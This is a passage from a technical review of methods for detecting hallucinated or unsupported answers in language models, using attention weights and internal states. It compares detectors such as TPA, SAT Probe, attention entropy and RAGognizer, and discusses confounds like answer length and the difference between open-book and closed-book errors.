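- Pathway alignment is the cosine similarity between the vector that the attention heads add and the one that the feed-forward network adds. It is near 1 if they push in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they oppose each other.

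The detector is a classifier trained on labelled citations. Its best AUROC was 0.715 for the 3B model and 0.737 for the 8B model, compared with 0.638 and 0.670 for perplexity, which needs no training. At the paper's threshold, only a third of the citations it flagged for the 8B model were wrong. The reported 37.5% improvement over ReDeEP's scores comes from the classifier that performed worst with those scores (an AUROC of 0.737 against 0.536). With another classifier, the AUROCs were 0.736 and 0.613.

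Correct citations had higher parametric force in both models. This seems to contradict ReDeEP, which links strong feed-forward activity to hallucination. But parametric force measures the length of the vector that the feed-forward networks add, while ReDeEP measures how much they change the model's word predictions, and a long vector doesn't necessarily change the predicted word. The tasks also differ, since FACTUM scores only the digit of a citation. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward networks may be confirming what the model has read.

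Correct citations also had more weight on the attention sink, but Bazarova and colleagues often found strong weight on the first token in unfaithful answers. An analyst therefore can't assume in advance whether high sink weight indicates a faithful answer or an unfaithful one.

Dassen and colleagues argue that the sign of a correct citation changes with model size. In the 3B model, pathway alignment was higher for correct citations, so the attention heads and the feed-forward network reinforced each other. In the 8B model it was lower, which they interpret as the two contributing separate information.

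That reversal appears with only one of the three classifiers, logistic regression. With the other two, alignment in the 8B model was higher for correct citations, as it was in the 3B model. One of those two was about as accurate as logistic regression (0.736 against 0.737). The 8B analysis also used only the 25% of components most correlated with the labels, while the 3B analysis used all of them. Two models analysed differently aren't enough to establish a trend with model size.

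### TPA and the seven sources of a word

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to divide the whole probability of each generated token among the initial embedding, the attention heads, the feed-forward networks and the final normalisation step. They calculate the token's probability from the residual stream before and after each component and credit the component with the difference. Because the probability after one component is the starting point for the next, the differences add up exactly to the token's final probability.

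They then divide the attention heads' contribution among the question, the retrieved context, the earlier response tokens and the current token, which brings the total to seven sources.

TPA computes the total exactly but divides it only approximately. It uses a softmax to split each layer's attention contribution among the heads by how strongly each supports the chosen word, so even a head that lowers the word's score gets a small share of the credit. Within each head, it divides the credit in proportion to attention weight. In the museum example, all of the head's support for "9" came from the word "Admission" in the response, but TPA would credit 80% of it to the leaflet, which received 80% of the weight. The seven-way split therefore still assumes that weight equals influence within a head.

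To build a detector, Lu and colleagues average the seven contributions separately for each part of speech, because heavy reliance on feed-forward networks is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. This gives 126 numbers per answer, and they train an ensemble of decision-tree classifiers on these numbers using labelled answers. On RAGTruth, the AUROC was 0.79 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.87 for LLaMA-2-13B, 0.82 for Llama-3-8B, 0.91 for Mistral-7B and 0.82 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

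The comparison on the other data set, Dolly, contains an error. For LLaMA-2-7B, Lu and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.51 for ReDeEP and 0.71 for TPA. The 0.51 is the Pearson correlation that Sun and colleagues reported for ReDeEP. They reported an AUROC of 0.79, so ReDeEP scored higher than TPA on that model.

The patterns the classifier learned make some sense, but some of them differ between models. A low contribution from the context to nouns is an important warning sign in both LLaMA-2 models, while Llama-3-8B's detector relies more on prepositions. A high contribution from the final normalisation step to numbers signals hallucination in LLaMA-2-7B and faithfulness in LLaMA-2-13B. Lu and colleagues conclude that a detector has to learn these patterns for each model. TPA is slow, taking about 20 seconds per answer in their implementation on an Nvidia A100.

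## Do unfaithful answers and closed-book errors leave different signals?

Unfaithful answers and closed-book errors seem to leave overlapping but different signals. Detectors are much less accurate when the model answers without a document, and a simple entropy score that does well on one data set with passages does poorly on three without them. The data sets differ in other ways too, so neither result is conclusive. In most of them, the right answers are both true and supported by the context and the wrong answers are neither, so a detector that separates them could be responding to either property.

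### What is left to measure without a document

Without a document, the mass share is zero in every row that gives the response any weight, and the lookback ratio is undefined because it divides zero weight by zero tokens. Code that treats the whole prompt as context, as the original lookback ratio does, still returns a number, but it measures attention to the instructions and the question.

Suppose a visitor asks for the museum's price and there is no leaflet. While the model writes the answer, an attention head puts 0.50 of its weight on the first token, 0.05 on the instructions, 0.25 on the question and 0.20 on the response so far. The total weight on everything before the response is 0.80. With the leaflet, this total was 0.90 for the supported "8" and 0.75 for the invented "children". Because 0.80 falls between those values, it doesn't show that the document is missing.

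Entropy is still defined, but it covers only the instructions, the question and the response. Its maximum is 3.22 nats for 25 tokens and 6.93 if the prompt also has a 1,000-token document, so values from the two settings are not comparable.

The usual argument for treating high entropy as a warning also fails without a document, because it assumes that a supported answer has matching words there. No earlier position contains the price, whether the model gets it right or wrong. Concentrated attention then means only that a head attends mostly to some word of the question or answer, and van Dijk's mostly closed-book tests linked extreme concentration to wrong answers. RAUQ avoids this problem because it associates correct answers with attention to the preceding token, which is present with or without a document.

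*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023), an early study of closed-book questions, found that attention to the question can still be informative. One of its questions asks for the birth year of a named basketball player. The paper calls the name a constraint because a correct answer has to fit it. Earlier research had suggested that feed-forward networks add stored information about the player to the vectors at the name's positions, and that attention heads then carry it to the last position, where the model generates the answer. If the heads attend only weakly to the name, little of that information reaches the last position.

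Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the length of the vector that the attention heads move from the name to the last position. This length depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. In Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, answers were more often correct when the vector was longer.

They also built a detector, SAT Probe, from the weights alone. For constraint $k$ they take each head's largest weight on any of the constraint's tokens, collect these values in a vector $A_k$, and fit a logistic regression to labelled answers:

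$$P_k = \sigma(w \cdot A_k + b)$$

$P_k$ is the estimated probability that the answer satisfies the constraint, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If a question has several constraints, such as a book's author and period, the detector multiplies their probabilities. An answer with 0.9 for the author and 0.6 for the period scores 0.54.

On ten data sets with more than 40,000 prompts, SAT Probe was about as accurate as the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer), though often slightly worse. A classifier that used both did best in most cases. In the two smaller models, SAT Probe could also detect failures partway through the layers, which would save about half the computing time on failed answers in most of the data sets.

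SAT Probe requires the constraint words to be identified, which is easy in questions built from a template and harder in ordinary ones. Attention to a name also depends on how well known the name is. A regression on the attention weights predicted the popularity of the basketball players with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Weak attention may therefore partly reflect an obscure name, although SAT Probe was more accurate than popularity alone.

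These results complicate any score meant for both settings. Attention to the question's key words is a good sign in a closed-book answer, but when there is a document, it is not evidence that the document supports the answer. Because each row of attention weights sums to one, attention to the question may also have reduced the weight on the document.

### Predictions for the four cells

The museum table classified statements by whether the leaflet supports them and whether they are true. For the same leaflet and answer, the model computes the same attention weights whether or not the museum really charges children, so no attention statistic can separate the two cases. Truth can affect attention only through training, because a model has usually seen true statements more often than false ones and may process them differently.

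Support is different because the leaflet is part of the input. If the context share is high when the model takes its words from the leaflet and low otherwise, we can predict the following.

| Answer | Cell | Where the words come from | Expected context share | What a low-share alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "opens at 10 am" | Supported, true | Leaflet | High | Stays off, correctly |
| "opens at 10 am" | Supported, true | Memory | Low | Goes off, wrongly |
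| "costs 8 euros" | Supported, false | Leaflet | High | Stays off, correctly |
| "children enter free" | Unsupported, true or false | Memory or a guess | Low | Goes off, correctly |
| "costs 9 euros" | Unsupported, true | Memory | Low or high | Depends on the head |

A true answer from memory appears three times in the table, and the correct verdict changes with the leaflet. The opening time is faithful because the leaflet supports it, even if the model never used the leaflet. The context share reflects where the words came from, so it wrongly flags this answer. This could happen often with well-known facts, which a model can state from memory.

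The alarm is right to flag free entry for children, even if the museum offers it, because the leaflet doesn't support the claim. It may miss the price of 9 euros, which comes from the model's training and is also unsupported, because a later layer can override a head that attended to the leaflet's "8".

The stale price of 8 euros is a faithful copy of a false passage, so its context share should be as high as for a true passage. If the model would answer 9 euros without the leaflet but writes 8 with it, the 8 almost certainly came from the leaflet. A false passage is therefore a better test of copying than a true one.

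A data set that contains only supported true answers and unsupported false ones can't show whether a statistic tracks support or truth. Telling them apart requires examples where they disagree, such as answers to questions about passages that a researcher has altered.

### Entropy with and without an evidence passage

Aiersilan tested attention entropy on one data set with passages and three without. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned and stored at 4 bits per weight so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. Each data set contributed up to 400 items, about half of them correct:

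- HaluEval-QA supplies a passage with each question.
- TruthfulQA supplies questions that invite common misconceptions. Aiersilan paired the correct choice with one wrong choice picked at random.
- FEVER supplies claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, but the model does not see the Wikipedia text.
- A synthetic set pairs true and false statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The two statements in a pair differ only in the key word.

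The models read these answers but did not write them. The score is the entropy of the attention row at the last answer token, averaged over the heads of one layer, and a high value counts as a sign of hallucination. The table gives the best AUROC among the first, middle and last layers.

| Data set | Passage | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | Yes | 0.941 (first) | 0.902 (first) | 0.866 (first) |
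| TruthfulQA | No | 0.603 (last) | 0.581 (last) | 0.489 (middle) |
| FEVER | No | 0.686 (middle) | 0.580 (middle) | 0.609 (last) |
| Synthetic | No | 0.639 (last) | 0.774 (middle) | 0.683 (last) |

Aiersilan concludes that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer, and that the effect disappears when there is no passage.

Right and wrong answers can still be told apart inside the model when there is no passage. A linear classifier trained on hidden states reached at least 0.90 on every data set, including the three without passages. Its perfect or near-perfect scores on the synthetic set are somewhat doubtful, because the same items may have appeared in both the training and the test data. The set has 400 items but draws on only 78 facts, each with one true and one false statement. That makes 156 distinct items, so the rest must be repeats unless some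 facts appear in several wordings.

Entropy needs no training, so repeats can't inflate its AUROC in that way, but they do reduce the effective sample size. If there are only 78 independent pairs, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.05, and all three synthetic results are still at least three standard errors above chance. Attention entropy is therefore somewhat informative about closed-book errors, but much less so than on HaluEval-QA.

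### Is it the evidence?

Choosing the best block by its AUROC inflates the results, but only slightly. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of three such scores would average about 0.52. This bias matters for the weakest results but can't explain AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, even the best block was below 0.5, so in all three blocks the score was related to errors slightly in the opposite direction from the one assumed.

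The choice of the first block is a bigger problem for the explanation. That block computes its queries and keys from each token's embedding and position, before attention has mixed information between tokens. Its attention row at the last answer token can therefore depend on which token that is, which tokens come before it and how far back they are, but not on what the sentence as a whole means.

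"Relevant tokens" can then only mean tokens similar to the answer's last token. If the right answer ends in "60" and the passage contains "60", a head can match them, while a wrong answer ending in "70" may have no match. Such a match is related to support but is a much weaker condition, because an answer that wrongly gives the museum's Monday opening time as "10 am" would also end in words from the leaflet.

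The last token may also differ between right and wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the passage. Li and colleagues print one pair in which the right answer is "Conservative" and the wrong one is "Labour Party", so the entropy comes from the row of "Conservative" in one case and of "Party" in the other. If ChatGPT also wrote some wrong answers as full sentences, those would end in a full stop, while a right answer might be a bare name. A full stop and a name have different embeddings, so their rows in the first block could have very different entropy.

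Word overlap with the passage is another possible explanation, but it is unclear whether it would favour right or wrong answers. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* found more overlap for wrong answers when measured over whole answers, which would not favour the right ones. However, the first block's row depends most directly on the last token, so overlap over the whole answer may not predict the effect.

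Longer answers can have higher entropy because they add positions, but this direct effect is small. If the passage and question take 150 tokens, the maximum entropy is 5.03 nats with a right answer of 3 tokens and 5.09 with a wrong answer of 12. Lengthening the prompt from 100 to 200 tokens raises the maximum by 0.69 nats, about twelve times as much. Since the AUROC compares answers from different prompts, variation in prompt length would mostly hide the effect of the few extra answer tokens. Answer length matters more if longer answers also end differently.

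There is good reason to suspect that wrong answers in HaluEval-QA are longer than correct ones. The instruction given to ChatGPT allowed wrong answers about five extra words, and *The Illusion of Progress* shows in a plot that wrong answers in HaluEval are longer, though it reports no AUROC for length on that set. On three closed-book question sets, the length of a single answer reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. EigenScore, an established detector, correlated with length at 0.83 in one model and 0.89 in the other.

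The same pattern appears when documents are supplied. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, with the same question and source text for both answers in a pair. Hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, so every shorter answer is faithful. Length could therefore be a signal that unfaithful answers and closed-book errors share, without itself indicating that an answer is unsupported or false.

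### Controls that would decide

Aiersilan reports no control for length or word overlap. The simplest control would be to score the same 400 answers separately by length, by whether they end in a full stop, and by whether their last word occurs in the passage. If any of these scores comes close to 0.9, there is no need to explain the entropy result in terms of evidence.

A second control compares only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector that uses a model's internal states. It sorts answers into four equal groups by number of characters, and the detector's AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. The AUROC falls to 0.865 among the longest tenth of answers, but that group has only 31 answers and the uncertainty is about 0.08.

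*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses correlations to test whether a confidence score for closed-book answers merely tracks length. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, the correlation between score and length was between -0.13 and -0.16. After controlling for correctness, it was between -0.02 and -0.04. On TriviaQA, a correlation of up to -0.18 remained, so length still had some influence there.

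None of these controls changes the passage, and the claim is about the passage. The deciding experiment would keep HaluEval-QA's questions and answers and alter only the text in front of them, much as LUMINA does by swapping in a random document. Three explanations predict different results for the entropy score:

| Text supplied | Entropy follows support | Entropy follows matching words | Entropy follows the form of the answer |
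|---|---|---|---|
| The right passage | High AUROC | High AUROC | High AUROC |
| The right passage with its words shuffled | Falls | Mostly stays high | Stays high |
| A passage from another question | Falls | Falls | Stays high |

Given how the first block works, the middle or last column seems more likely than the first. In later blocks, where the model has combined information across tokens, the first column is possible.

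Even a clean result on HaluEval-QA would not separate support from truth, because its right answers are both supported by the passage and true, and its wrong answers are meant to be neither. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) also point out in *RAGognizer* that models can answer some HaluEval-QA questions from memory, so a right answer could come from either memory or the passage.

The tests with and without passages also limited inputs to 512 tokens. In a retrieval system with several thousand tokens of text, many words in the answer will match irrelevant passages by chance, so a score that depends on matching words would probably do worse.

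### Moving a detector from one kind of error to the other

If unfaithful answers and closed-book errors left the same signal, a detector trained on one should also find the other. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this early on with Llama-2-7B and Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of it. To study errors that the models made despite knowing the right answer, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts.

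The open-book set uses passages altered to contradict common knowledge. One passage states that a human diploid cell has 2 chromosomes, although the real number is 46, so an answer of "2" counts as grounded and "46" as a hallucination. In the museum table's terms, the grounded answers are supported and false, while the hallucinations are unsupported and true. HaluEval-QA leaves out both of these cells.

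The models preferred different sources. Llama-2-7B clearly favoured the remembered answer for 2,869 questions and the passage for 1,673. Goat-7B favoured the passage for 3,019 and the remembered answer for 1,261. Fine-tuning can evidently change how often a model copies a false passage.

In the closed-book set, each trivia question followed three examples with deliberately wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model could otherwise give the right answer but ranked it lower after these examples. The prompts labelled the examples "wrong answer" and put the same label before the space for the model's answer. A model that gave a wrong answer was arguably following the pattern correctly, so these cases may not resemble ordinary closed-book errors.

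Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations just before the answer. The classifiers beat chance in most layers on both data sets, but did poorly when trained on one and tested on the other. The signal carried over better between two related models. A classifier trained on Goat-7B worked on Llama-2-7B when the data set stayed the same, though less well than one trained on Llama-2-7B itself.

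The result does not prove that the errors differ internally, because the prompts differed too. One set used an altered passage and the other misleading examples, so a classifier may have learned the prompt format instead. The classifiers also used activations, not attention weights, so attention statistics such as context share or entropy might transfer better or worse.

Ridder and colleagues made the comparison with a single source of questions. Their detector, RAGognizer, is a small classifier that they attached to a middle layer of a language model and trained together with the model. The training answers came from prompts about Wikipedia facts dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the answering models to have learned. Correct answers had to come from the context, so learning signs of stored knowledge would not have helped the classifier in training.

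They tested it on questions about popular subjects, on the assumption that models already know the answers. The prompt contained a passage that agreed with the model's stored knowledge, one that contradicted it, or none at all. These are AUROC values for whole answers:

| Detector | What it uses | Passage agrees | Passage contradicts | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | Internal states, trained on support by a context | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.693 |
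| HallucinationProbes | Internal states, trained with stored knowledge as the main reference | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.723 |
| MiniCheck-7B | A separate model that checks text against a document | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| Perplexity | The model's word probabilities, no training | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.618 |

RAGognizer drops by 27 points without the passage, but this alone doesn't show that closed-book errors leave a different signal. HallucinationProbes drops by 25 points even though it was trained with stored knowledge in mind, and perplexity, which needs no training, drops by 19. Errors without a passage are evidently harder to find by any method. MiniCheck-7B also has no document to check against.

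The better evidence is that the ranking of the two trained detectors reverses. RAGognizer leads HallucinationProbes by 9 points when the passage contradicts what the model has stored but trails by 3 when there is no passage, as one would expect if each detector had partly learned the signal it was trained on. But the 3-point gap is small, and the detectors' different base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) may explain some of it.

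HallucinationProbes also gives a rough answer to whether such a detector tracks truth or support from the passage. If the labels follow the passage, as the aim of the test suggests, a detector that tracked only truth would flag faithful copies of a false passage and pass the remembered true answer, so its AUROC would be below 0.5. The HallucinationProbes detector scored 0.851, compared with 0.974 with agreeing passages, so it seems to respond to both, and mostly to support when a passage is present.

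Ridder and colleagues conclude that the signals left by unfaithful answers and closed-book errors overlap but are not identical. LEMON kept some of its accuracy on answers generated without documents, which is consistent with this conclusion.

The comparison with agreeing, contradicting and missing passages includes no attention statistic. Ridder and colleagues trained a lookback-ratio classifier on Qwen3-4B, but tested it only on two data sets that supply contexts. For whole answers it reached 0.875 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.944 on their own data, where RAGognizer reached 0.949. About half the prompts in their data lack the passage that contains the answer, so a detector can gain much of its accuracy by recognising prompts without the relevant evidence. They did not test whether the lookback ratio still works when the passage is present but false.
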